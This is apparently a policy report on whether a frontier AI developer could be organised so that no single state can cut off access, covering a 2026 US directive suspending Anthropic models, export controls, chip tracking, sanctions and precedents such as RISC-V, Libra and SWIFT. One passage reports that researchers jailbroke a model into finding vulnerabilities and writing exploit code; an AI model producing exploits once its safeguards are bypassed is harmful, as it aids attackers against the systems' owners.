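# Can a frontier AI developer be organised so that no single state can cut off access? Lessons from Intelsat, CERN, ITER and similar bodies

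## What does it mean for one state to cut off access to frontier AI?

A frontier AI developer trains artificial intelligence models at or near the highest existing capability. There are few such developers, and the strongest are American companies. Customers in most of the world use these models over the internet to write software, look for security flaws, do research and run offices. Those customers depend on both the company and the government whose laws it has to obey.

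That second dependence became clear in June 2026, when an order from the US Department of Commerce led the developer Anthropic to switch off two of the most capable models for every customer, Americans included. General access returned after nineteen days. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, by Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment (2026), notes that some people now argue that countries should pool their resources and build frontier models together. Pooling would help only if the joint developer were safer from such an order than Anthropic was. Whether a single state could shut it off would depend largely on how it was organised, including who owned it, who voted, who paid and where it was located.

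### The June 2026 episode

In April 2026 Anthropic, a company in San Francisco, showed an early version of Mythos, one of its Claude models, to a small group of industry partners. It held the model back from wider release because of its hacking ability. On 2 June the company extended the preview to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries, by Winter-Levy's count.

The same day, President Trump signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gives federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Participating developers can give the government access to their strongest models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count, using a classified benchmark of cyber capability. The order's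 section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for releasing them.

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released two models with the same underlying system. Fable 5 was for the general public and had heavy safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted partners. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company, who said that Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the government before the release and had the government's approval.

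Three days after the release, the government reversed course. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a directive arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It suspended access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. As Anthropic described it, the directive did not forbid Americans to use the models. But it took effect at once, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that all customers shared one cloud service and that sorting them by passport was impractical. Anthropic therefore switched both models off for everybody, but its older models stayed up because the directive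 covered only the two new ones.

The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, justified the directive by citing the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. The government did not publish the directive, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted at the time, but Reuters saw a copy of Lutnick's letter. A report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a "jailbreak", or way round Fable 5's safeguards, prompted the directive. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

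Anthropic replied that the finding was minor. It gave the same tasks to weaker models, both its own and competitors', and reported that many of them found the same flaws and that every model it tried could write the exploit code. These were a company's tests of its own product during a dispute, though more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported it in an open letter. Anthropic and the government had also clashed earlier in the year, when the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons and the government put it on a national security blacklist. Outsiders can't say with confidence how much of the order came from fear of hackers and how much from that earlier clash.

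Access returned in stages, and the government decided who got it first. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a letter of 26 June that let Anthropic's foreign staff and the organisations on an attached list use Mythos 5. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the list at more than 100 US-based companies and federal agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time". On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. That day Anthropic was still working out with the government how to extend Mythos 5 to the rest of its partners, including the foreign ones. Fable 5 was available again worldwide on 1 July.

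To have the restrictions lifted, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate on protocols for these models and future ones, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Lutnick added that he could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company did not meet its commitments. Some European lawmakers called the episode a "kill switch".

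OpenAI faced a milder restriction than Anthropic. It had been working with the administration on the release of its next model since before Anthropic's shutdown, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On 26 June, OpenAI announced that model, GPT-5.6, in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) and said that, at the government's request, only a small group of partners would get it for now. There were about 20 partners, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*, and the government approved each by name. OpenAI added that such a process should not become the long-term default.

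The public launch followed on 9 July, after further government testing. A White House official denied to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that anyone had given OpenAI clearance, saying "No such permission is required or granted". That may be formally right, but OpenAI still kept a finished model from nearly all its customers for thirteen days because the government asked it to.

The rules for next time are unclear. The administration reportedly finalised its voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still treated as unresolved whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

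A state cuts off access when it stops users, members or the developer itself from having a model or the things needed to run and improve one. Both episodes meet this definition. The directive of 12 June cut off users everywhere and also part of the developer, since Anthropic's foreign employees lost access to their own company's best models.

### Using a model and holding it

How easily a state can cut someone off from frontier AI depends a good deal on what they hold. The core of an AI model is its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. After training, the weights are in effect a file, and anyone who has the file and enough computers can run the model. Compute is the usual word for the specialised chips, and the data centres full of them, on which developers train and run models. Training a frontier model ties up an enormous amount of compute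 for one job. Answering a single question takes very little, but the total is large when hundreds of millions of people are asking.

Users of Fable 5 held neither weights nor compute. Someone in Lyon typed a request, the request travelled to a data centre where Anthropic or a cloud company ran the model, and the answer travelled back. The weights never left. A developer that works this way can stop the service from its own end, and a state that can command the developer can have it stopped the same evening. (Export-control experts told Reuters that a model in remote use is generally not exported at all, which is why some doubted that the Commerce Department had the authority to act.)

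Access is harder to cut off when the user holds the model's weights. Some developers publish the weights of their models, which are then called open-weight. A ministry that has downloaded such a model and runs it on its own machines needs nobody's permission to keep using it, and no order to the developer can retrieve the file. To stop the ministry, a state would have to act against the ministry itself or its machines.

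The drawback of open-weight models is that they trail the frontier, by some months on the common estimate, though *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the London defence institute RUSI, treats that figure as hard to prove. The analysis expects restrictions like those of June to push countries towards such models, and cites Singapore's national programme, which builds on the Chinese model family Qwen. Winter-Levy and colleagues call the gap between the best systems and the open or cheap alternatives the "frontier premium". If it is small, losing access to Fable 5 is a nuisance. If it is large and growing, an open-weight model is a poor substitute, and a country that wanted to make its successor would have to train it.

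### Four positions from which a state can act

A state needs some hold on a developer before it can cut anything off. There are four places to get one.

The host state is the country where the developer has its seat or facilities. It controls the police, the courts and the electricity grid, and it can search an office, refuse a researcher a visa or close a data centre without help from abroad.

A supplier state controls something the developer has to buy, most obviously advanced chips, but also cloud services or banking. It may have no other connection with the developer. For example, another government could block chip sales to a laboratory in Geneva with Swiss funding and staff.

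A developer can have a dominant member only if several states own or run it together. That member has enough votes or money to decide or block alone, so it may never have to issue an order, because it can vote down the budget or stop paying instead. Anthropic has no such members, though a state can become a part-owner of a company. RUSI notes that US officials have looked favourably on taking equity stakes in AI companies, after the government took 10% of the chipmaker Intel.

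A state can also act as the home country of the company, its staff or its investors, because its laws can apply to them abroad. A firm incorporated in one country that runs its data centres in another is still subject to the first country's laws. A government can forbid its citizens to work for a foreign project, or investment funds based there to invest in one. It can also have less direct influence over a company that needs to raise money. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the American public in the summer of 2026, and Bove observed that open hostility with the administration could hinder the sale, as could the risk that officials might turn the models off again.

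In June the United States held three of the four positions. It was Anthropic's home and its host, and the big cloud companies that resell Anthropic's models (Amazon, Google and Microsoft) are American. Losing one of these positions would not have changed much. Even if all of Anthropic's data centres had been in Norway, Lutnick's letter would still have gone to people in San Francisco who could switch the models off.

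### The single-state test

We can therefore judge any proposed design by whether, if one state withdrew its cooperation, the existing service would continue and the developer could still train new models. This report calls this the single-state test. Cooperation here means licences, deliveries, permits, votes and money. The test excludes sabotage and military force, which few organisations of any kind would survive.

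The two questions need separate answers because service and development require different resources. To keep a trained model in service, a developer needs a copy of the weights and enough working computers out of the state's reach, and staff who may lawfully work with them. To train the next model, it needs far more: many new chips, electricity, researchers and a great deal of money, and it needs them again for the model after that. The ministry with the downloaded model could keep using it but could not develop its successor. It would not suffer from this for a while, perhaps a long while if progress is slow.

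Anthropic failed to maintain service, since both models were gone within hours. Its older models kept running only because the directive left them out. The episode is weaker evidence about development, because it lasted only nineteen days and the directive did not touch the company's chips or data centres. But the directive did shut foreign staff out of the two best models, and a year-long ban on those terms would probably have slowed development.

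GPT-5.6 doesn't fit either question neatly. OpenAI had already trained it, and the older models stayed available, but almost nobody could use GPT-5.6 until the government was satisfied. The test is too coarse for this case, which matters because a developer gains little from being able to train models it cannot release.

The test is more useful if it is applied to every state in turn and specifies how long service would continue. A design that removes Washington's power to cut off access may give the same power to the new host. Service could continue for a month, until some licence expires, or for several years, until the chips wear out, and those are very different kinds of protection.

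### Why Intelsat, CERN and ITER

People who propose a multinational AI developer often cite three shared technical organisations that states have already built. One is Intelsat, which began in 1964 as a joint venture of governments to own and run a worldwide system of communications satellites. The United States had most of the technology, and the other members wanted both the service and a say in it. Today's middle powers are in a similar position. They have real AI talent, money or industry, but cannot match the United States or China alone.

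CERN, the particle physics laboratory founded in 1954 on the French-Swiss border near Geneva, lets its members share machines that none of them would pay for alone. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, is the usual example of rivals building something expensive together. Its seven members include the United States, China and Russia, and they contribute mostly parts instead of cash. Of the three bodies, only Intelsat sold a service that its customers would have missed the same day. CERN and ITER do research, so a state that stops cooperating with them does its damage over years.

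## By what means can a state cut off a developer, and what could others withhold in return?

Anthropic obeyed the June 2026 directive because it is an American company. A developer elsewhere could ignore such a directive, but it would still buy American chips, software and services, and US law still applies to many of those after they leave the country. Other states have similar powers, but the American ones apply to far more of what an AI developer needs.

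### Export controls

An export control is a law that forbids passing listed goods, software or knowledge to foreigners without a licence. In the United States the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, runs the system. Whether a seller needs a licence usually depends on the item, the destination country and who will use it there.

Sellers have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and in November 2026 the US government extended the requirement to five more countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) names Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as countries where there is a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. Companies with headquarters in the United States don't need the new licence as long as the seller files reports. A Singaporean cloud company therefore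 needs US permission to import chips that an American competitor in Singapore can import without it. The Commerce Secretary can add any other country after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The rule took effect on the day it was published, and the public comment period came afterwards.

The controls also cover goods that never enter the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over a foreign-made item if its maker used certain American technology, software or equipment to produce it. This covers practically every advanced chip, because the leading factories all use American machines. If a European company designed its own AI chip to avoid relying on Nvidia and had the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produce it, the chip would still fall under US jurisdiction. According to the American law firm Morrison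 Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the November rule kept the worldwide scope of this provision for advanced chips. Most allied countries don't need a licence for such chips today, but the US government already has the legal authority to require one and could do so quickly.

The US Commerce Department could cut off a developer with a single letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains the "is informed" letter, in which the department confidentially tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Commerce used such a letter to stop Anthropic in June, and it could send Nvidia a similar letter about one customer.

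Export controls apply to knowledge too. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a colleague with a French passport, US law treats this as an export to France, called a "deemed export". An AI developer with foreign researchers may therefore need licences to share controlled technology among its own staff.

It is much less clear that a foreigner who merely uses a model receives an export. The essay in the Harvard Law Review argues that the law requires a "release" of technology, and a person who types a prompt never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. The Bureau wrote in 2016 that potential access is not a release. The regulations also exempt compiled programs from the deemed-export rule, although a skilled engineer can sometimes recover the source code from them. Commerce could reply that users can copy a model through distillation, which means training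 another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. Employees who handle the weights are in a weaker position, since that access probably does count as a release.

The company Legion Legaltech sued the government over the directive on 23 June, eleven days after the models went offline. Even a strong legal case is little use against an order that takes effect the same evening.

### Weights, rented chips and tracking

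The rules on three matters changed in late 2026, or are about to.

No entry on the US control list now covers model weights as such. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had created one, which would have extended to some weights trained abroad on American chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule deleted the category, as Morrison Foerster note. The government can still write to an individual company, as it did in June. Published weights are largely outside the controls because the regulations exempt widely available software. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls on such models can work only at other points in the chain.

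The law on rented chips became stricter in November. Before then, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could rent them in, say, a Malaysian data centre. Now a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide a significant amount of computing to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million points of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, is rated at just under 16,000, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. Data centres that work as one system count together.

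This rule is aimed at China, but it matters to any developer that relies on American chips because the licence requirement continues after the sale. An operator that takes on a Chinese customer years later needs permission, even if it bought the chips from someone else. The United States is therefore regulating how chip owners use their chips in third countries. The Bureau also lists possible consequences for countries that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions and a lower standing in the export control system.

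Checks on where chips are will probably come next. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. His was the last approval needed, though the package is not yet law (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). One of the three, the Chip Security Act, would have Commerce require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips abroad, which could be done through inspections, company declarations or signals from the chips themselves. The industry's trade association called the requirements "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said that Nvidia's staff had privately told him that tracking was feasible (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking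 Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

On 30 November, without waiting for the law, Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" (specialised firms that buy its chips and rent out the computing) outside the United States will have to run its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the company gave no start date, and that researchers at Georgetown University put the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles at best, which is good enough to show that a chip has left Norway. Tracking doesn't disable a chip, but it lets the US government see who has which chips, which makes a later order easier to enforce.

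Nvidia also reportedly asks neoclouds for customer lists before it allocates chips, and can take chips back if a data centre runs late (Faisal 2026, *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, citing a report in The Information). A developer that rents from a neocloud in Europe would probably be on such a list.

### Sanctions, banks, clouds and visas

Sanctions are broader than export controls. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, or IEEPA, the president can declare an emergency over a foreign threat, then freeze a foreigner's property and forbid Americans to deal with them. The Treasury administers most sanctions. They can cover payments and services as well as goods, and the sanctions on Russia already forbid some cloud services. Unlike export controls, IEEPA cannot be used to restrict "informational materials". That exemption might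 protect a chatbot's answers, as Legion Legaltech has argued in its lawsuit, according to the Harvard Law Review essay. Applying it to a bank account or an electricity contract would be much harder.

US sanctions are effective far outside the United States because most international payments in dollars go through accounts at American banks. A foreign bank that keeps serving a sanctioned customer risks losing its own accounts there, so Swiss and Norwegian banks tend to drop such a customer even when their own law lets them keep it.

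The US can also cut off a developer through cloud companies, because Amazon, Microsoft and Google must follow US orders wherever their data centres are. A developer may depend on them for computing, for reaching its customers, or just for email and code storage. It may also depend on American AI. In *The Moonshot*, a plan for a frontier developer owned by middle powers, Leicht (2026) expects AI agents to do most of the work inside such developers by 2027. A new developer would at first have to buy those agents from American rivals, and Anthropic already limits the use of its best models for building competing ones.

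Visa restrictions are the slowest way for a state to cut off a developer. The US government can keep foreign researchers out of American laboratories and conferences, but refusing them visas doesn't stop them from working in Geneva.

### An example: a developer in Geneva with chips in Norway

Suppose a company has its headquarters in Geneva, employs no Americans, owns many Nvidia chips in a Norwegian data centre and holds the weights of its own model. The US government decides to stop it, and neither Switzerland nor Norway helps. The timings in the table are rough estimates based on the speed of the June order and the usual delay between ordering chips and using them.

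| US measure | Who has to act | Existing service | Training of new models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to the developer, as in June | Nobody under US authority | No effect | No effect |
| Letter to Nvidia naming the developer | Nvidia and its resellers | No effect until chips wear out, in several years | Slows within months, as new chips fail to arrive |
| Licence requirement for all of Norway | Exporters of advanced chips | Same as above | Same as above, for every non-American buyer in Norway |
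| Blacklisting by the Commerce Department | Anyone who supplies goods or software under US control | Weakens over months, without spare parts and updates | Slows within weeks or months |
| Order to American cloud companies | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Customers who come through them lose access the same day | Stops the same day on any rented American computers |
| Full sanctions under IEEPA | American firms at once, foreign banks and suppliers by choice | In danger within days or weeks | In danger within days or weeks |
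| Visa refusals | US border and consular officials | No effect | Slight effect over years |

Who owns the chips makes the biggest difference to the service. If the Geneva company rented its computing from an American cloud company's site in Norway, a repeat of the June order would shut it down as fast as it did Anthropic. A European neocloud would be safer, but it also needs Nvidia's next delivery and might drop a customer to get it. Only chips the developer owns, in a building it or a friendly government controls, would keep running after a letter to Nvidia.

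Sanctions are the main danger to a developer that has got this far. The Norwegian electricity company could legally sell it power under Norwegian law, but might find no bank willing to handle the payments. However, imposing sanctions through an IEEPA order is a more drastic step than sending Nvidia a letter, because the president has to declare an emergency and name a foreign company in a friendly country as the threat. So the most likely American measure is probably a quiet stop to chip deliveries. The Geneva developer would then pass the first half of the single-state test for a few years, but fail the second half within roughly one generation of chips.

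Norway could stop the service faster than Washington could, by ordering the data centre to shut down. The example partly passes the test against the United States, but only by relying on Norway's goodwill.

### How little compute there is outside the United States

Friendly countries do not already have enough chips for a developer to do without new deliveries. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI counted about 1,079,000 "H100-equivalents" (computing power expressed as a number of H100 chips) in the United States, almost fourteen times the 79,000 in the other six members of the G7. Epoch can count only the clusters it has identified, so the ratio is more informative than the totals. Some of the 79,000 are in data centres that American companies own, where a US order would still apply.

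Both sides have built much more since then, but the number of chips a newcomer needs has also grown. Leicht estimates that a middle-power developer would need at least 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips over four years, and 5 to 6 gigawatts to run them. Even counting each chip as one H100, which considerably understates its performance, that would be 38 times what Epoch found in the six countries combined. Leicht suggests that governments start by handing over their research supercomputers and renting whatever computing capacity is available. That would get researchers working, but the project would still depend on steady deliveries from Nvidia for years.

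### What others could withhold

The United States depends on other countries to make its AI chips. Nvidia designs them in California, and TSMC manufactures most of them in Taiwan. TSMC relies on lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML to print the tiny patterns on the silicon. ASML is the only maker of the most advanced type, which uses extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). AI chips also need stacks of very fast memory, most of which come from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea. Micron is the American supplier.

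Leicht proposes to turn these dependencies into what he calls a "coercion shield". He argues that a government that blocked foreign access to AI models would be unlikely to sell unlimited chips to a foreign project meant to match those models. The United States could easily stop the chips, since nearly all of them come through one American firm. The project's member states would therefore warn that, if it did, they would withhold raw materials and ASML's machines, which American AI developers need, and memory chips as well if East Asian countries joined.

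The only demand behind the threat is that Nvidia be allowed to go on selling, which Nvidia wants to do anyway. Because Nvidia needs the upstream supplies to stay in business, it would have a reason to argue the project's case in Washington, where it has much more influence than Anthropic. Leicht also expects American officials to think the project will fail, so tolerating it would seem less risky to them than a disrupted chip supply. He accepts that this could change once the project started to succeed.

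There is one good precedent for such a threat working. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare-earth metals, which American carmakers and weapons makers need. That November, after talks between the two presidents, the United States suspended for a year a rule that had extended its export controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies. China, however, does not rely on the United States for its defence, and it could decide alone.

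Leicht's argument about Nvidia looks weaker now than it did in June. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, helped get an earlier chip restriction removed from the defence bill. By December 2026 its chief executive was answering senators' questions about smuggling, Congress was close to passing stricter limits, and Nvidia was tracking its customers to help the government. The company still has great influence, but it has been using less of it to resist export controls.

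Leicht's argument also contains a tension. He wants allies to build their own developer because, in his words, "No interdependence and rational economic incentive truly binds this sort of administration", but the shield works only if interdependence does bind it, at least through Nvidia. If a threat to chip supplies can keep Washington selling chips, it might also keep Washington selling access to models, for a fraction of the roughly $500 billion that Leicht expects the project to cost.

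### When leverage is worth having

How much countries should spend on such leverage depends on how AI develops. Winter-Levy and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment describe four scenarios, based on the speed of progress at the frontier and the size of the gap they call the frontier premium.

In "Chokepoint World", progress is fast and the gap is large. Companies learn to prevent distillation, the United States keeps its lead in chips, and national security agencies push to keep the best models from most foreigners. The authors think some middle powers would then do best to hold a position in the supply chain that makes the United States reluctant to cut them off. In "Tiered Access", the gap is large but progress is slow, and some countries get better models than others. In "Transform or Die", progress is fast and the gap is small. Good models are available to everybody, and a country has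 to transform to survive. In "Adopt for Advantage", progress is slow and the gap is small, and the gains go to whoever makes best use of models that anyone can get.

A frontier developer that no single state could cut off would be most valuable in Chokepoint World and the other scenario with a large gap. According to the paper, supply-chain leverage is useful in almost every scenario. This supports investing in ASML or memory chips whether or not anyone builds a joint developer, but it doesn't show that one developer is the best use of the leverage.

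But Chokepoint World is also where the United States would be least willing to give way. If its officials believed that a few months' lead in AI would decide a contest with China, they might accept considerable damage to keep a rival developer small.

### Would the threat be believed?

A threat to withhold supplies works only if the other side expects the threatener to carry it out. Withholding ASML's EUV machines would also hurt the members. Most of the machines go to factories in Taiwan and South Korea, which supply the whole world. If ASML stopped supplying TSMC, the chip shortage would affect American AI companies, European carmakers and the joint developer itself, whose Nvidia chips come from the same factories. The members could limit the embargo to factories on American soil, but then Nvidia could still get most of its chips from Taiwan.

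Timing also puts states that retaliate at a disadvantage. Washington can stop chip deliveries in a day, but withholding new lithography machines would reduce output only a year or more later, and the machines already in place would keep working. Withholding maintenance and spare parts would have an effect sooner. Withholding memory would be fastest, because no AI chip can ship without it, but that depends on South Korea.

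The threat may also work only once. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* (2026) describes such leverage as possibly a "depreciating asset", because suppliers and customers find alternatives after the first use. Even an unused threat would encourage the United States to support other suppliers. Yet the developer would need protection throughout a four-year construction period and for every chip generation after that.

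Washington could also offer one member a good deal instead of confronting the whole group. Leicht asks whether Britain, for example, would refuse if the United States promised large investments in data centres and a broad exemption from export controls. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join in the first place. The Stanford FSI memo predicts the same tactic against any organised alternative to the American and Chinese technology suppliers. Leicht proposes that members commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure in advance, in a form that a country cannot take back if it leaves. That might keep the developer funded, but it wouldn't force a government that had left to withhold any chips or machines.

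The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law in force since December 2023, is a partial answer to separate deals. It lets the Union restrict exports in response to economic pressure, and a qualified majority of governments can decide to use it, so no single country could block the decision. The procedure takes months, however, and governments would still have to vote to cut off supplies to the United States, which leads NATO.

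That military dependence may be the most serious weakness. South Korea relies on American troops against North Korea, Taiwan on American weapons and possibly American intervention against China, and most European countries on the United States through NATO. Leicht expects Washington to extend any dispute over the project to security and trade. The London think tank Chatham House argues that for states with acute security threats, siding with a superpower can be the most rational choice, even though it leaves them exposed if the relationship deteriorates. Taiwan and South Korea, which have the strongest hold on the chip supply, both face such threats.

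Some governments will prefer to build leverage without making threats. The research group Forethought suggests hosting secure data centres for American AI companies in return for guaranteed access, using the models so widely that cutting off access would be costly, and buying shares in the companies. These measures are cheaper and carry less risk of retaliation, but they mainly give the company a reason to continue the service. In June, Anthropic wanted to keep its foreign customers, but the US government overruled it. Such measures would help to the extent that the company could persuade officials or that officials themselves cared about the lost business.

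The United States is meanwhile organising the suppliers on its own terms. In December 2025 it started Pax Silica, a group of countries that aims to secure the AI supply chain, and Japan, South Korea, Australia, Britain and the Netherlands took part in the first summit. In mid-November 2026 the United States, India and eight other countries signed the group's San Francisco Declaration, which Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) describes as an agreement to treat the protection of critical technology supply chains as a shared endeavour. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that it sets up five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions. So the declaration would not legally prevent a signatory from withholding supplies, but a signatory that did so would be breaking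 with a group whose stated purpose is to keep those supplies secure.

A coalition of the EU, Canada and Australia, which Leicht sees as the likely core, could threaten to withhold raw materials and ASML's machines, but not TSMC's chips or Korean memory. It would not fully control the machines either. Some of ASML's key parts come from the United States, including the light sources that its San Diego subsidiary makes, and the Dutch government decides on the export licences. Under American pressure, the Dutch have kept ASML from shipping EUV machines to China since 2019. The MATCH Act, one of the bills in the defence package, would further restrict what ASML may sell and service, and Faisal reports that partner countries would have 150 days to align their own controls. The coalition's strongest threat is therefore to use export controls that the United States has already persuaded the Netherlands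 to use on its behalf.

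## Does a neutral seat or a treaty protect an organisation from outside pressure?

The developer in that example began in Geneva, but the strongest developers today are American. The US government would probably stop one from moving abroad, though moving might seem quicker than building a new developer because an existing one already has models, staff and customers.

### Could an American developer leave?

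*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* (2026), an essay by Anders Woodruff of Redwood Research, an AI safety group in California, made this case four months before the directive against Anthropic. Woodruff argues that a company leaving to escape the US government's control could not keep renting computing power from American cloud providers, so it would have to take its chips, employees, money and intellectual property with it, including the model weights.

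The president could block most of that without asking Congress. Shipping chips out of the country counts as an export even if the owner is sending them to itself, so the Commerce Department could require a licence and refuse to grant it. The emergency powers law IEEPA would let the president freeze the company's dealings with foreigners, and Woodruff thinks any relocation would require such dealings. Breaking either set of rules is a crime that can lead to prison.

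The company could not leave secretly either. Smugglers tend to move chips in batches of a few thousand, while a frontier developer would need to move millions, along with hundreds or thousands of staff. Any bank, cloud provider or shipping firm that helped would also risk penalties.

The remaining option is to leave without the assets. Woodruff accepts that individuals could probably emigrate with their own savings, but thinks the company would lose its place at the frontier. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have almost all their AI data centres in the United States, and the government could press chipmakers not to supply replacements. The weights would be easier to move, but a strong model that appeared abroad without a long training run would look suspicious. Woodruff doubts that researchers could rebuild the model from memory.

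Woodruff also expects the White House, Congress and most of the public to support blocking a company's move abroad, even to an allied country. He compares the likely shock to Lockheed Martin announcing a move to Canada. He concludes that companies can't credibly threaten to leave when they want to avoid regulation.

The events of June support Woodruff on political will. The government acted against Anthropic within three days of a release, over a much smaller matter than a departure. In the LessWrong discussion of his essay, some readers had objected that the administration was letting companies sell advanced chips abroad because it was profitable. Woodruff accepted this as weak evidence of leniency, but replied that chip exports enrich American firms, whereas a departing developer would take its profits elsewhere. November's new licence rules have since weakened the objection.

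The legal argument is less certain. IEEPA requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes at least substantially from abroad, and a Californian company that wants to move to Toronto does not easily fit that description. Woodruff responds that the government has interpreted the phrase broadly. He also notes that the Supreme Court's ruling against President Trump's tariffs concerned taxes, whereas the law was written for blocking transactions. A company could still sue, but its chips would stay in America during the case.

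The weights would probably be the easiest thing to move. Cloud companies run American models in European and Asian data centres, so copies of the weights are already abroad, though under American control. To stop a transfer, the government would probably need another letter like the one in June.

Woodruff may also underrate how much knowledge people can take with them. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and reached the frontier within a few years. They relied on American chips, cloud services and investors, which suggests that those are harder to replace than the knowledge. So the essay makes a strong case that an existing company couldn't relocate against the government's will, but its argument applies much less to a new developer abroad that hires researchers who choose to emigrate.

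### Three organisations with neutral seats

An organisation that can move, or that starts in a neutral country, may still depend on others. RISC-V, Libra and SWIFT experienced this very differently.

RISC-V is an open standard that defines the basic instructions a processor understands. Anyone may build a chip that follows it without paying a fee. A foundation in the United States looked after the standard, which had begun as an American university project with Pentagon support. Reuters' *US-based chip-tech group moving to Switzerland over trade curb fears* (2019) reported more than 325 members, including the American company Qualcomm and the Chinese companies Alibaba and Huawei. Some foreign members worried that Washington might one day restrict their access. The chief executive, Calista Redmond, said there had been no restrictions so far, according to The Elec, a Korean trade publication.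 The board unanimously approved the move to Switzerland, and in March 2020 the organisation became a Swiss association.

The move met no resistance, and members have gone on using the standard. But the foundation had little that a government could seize. It owned no factories and the specification was already public, so a company in Shenzhen could have kept its copy whatever happened in the United States. For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent is publishing its model weights. RISC-V International describes the benefit of the move modestly, as "calming concerns of political disruption". American members remained subject to American law. In 2023 several members of Congress urged the Commerce Department to restrict what American companies and individuals contribute to RISC-V, and the department later said it was reviewing the question.

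In June 2019, Facebook and a group of partner companies announced a digital currency called Libra. They based the association that would run it in Geneva, and its head of policy, Dante Disparte, told Swissinfo that the city would keep the project connected to the international financial system. Governments objected at once. France's finance minister said he could not allow Libra on European soil. In October, two US senators wrote to Visa, Mastercard and Stripe, warning them to expect closer scrutiny of all their payment business if they took part, and within days all three had left. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, then promised Congress that his company would not help launch Libra anywhere in the world until US regulators approved.

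After that promise, Swiss approval could not have been enough. The association applied for a Swiss licence in April 2020, scaled back its plans and renamed itself Diem. In May 2021 it withdrew the application, which was "already at an advanced stage" according to *Diem withdraws licence application in Switzerland* (2021) by FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator. FINMA explained that the project would now start in the US with a dollar-based currency. *Facebook-backed cryptocurrency plans U.S. launch for later this year* (Ortutay, 2021) reported that the association, by then Facebook and 25 other companies, had partnered with the Californian bank Silvergate. The currency never launched, and in January 2022 the association sold its assets to Silvergate's parent company after talks with US regulators had convinced its managers that they could not go ahead.

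Libra's opponents had real concerns about money laundering and control of the currency, and not all of them were American. Libra is still a useful warning for a private AI developer, because the United States could put pressure on the Geneva-based project through its members. Visa and Mastercard had far more to lose in the United States than they could gain from Libra.

SWIFT is the closest of the three to an AI service, because its customers notice the same day if it stops. Banks use it to send one another payment instructions. It is a cooperative under Belgian law, owned by the banks that use it. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained large amounts of its data by subpoena, which was possible because SWIFT stored a copy of its traffic in a data centre in Virginia.

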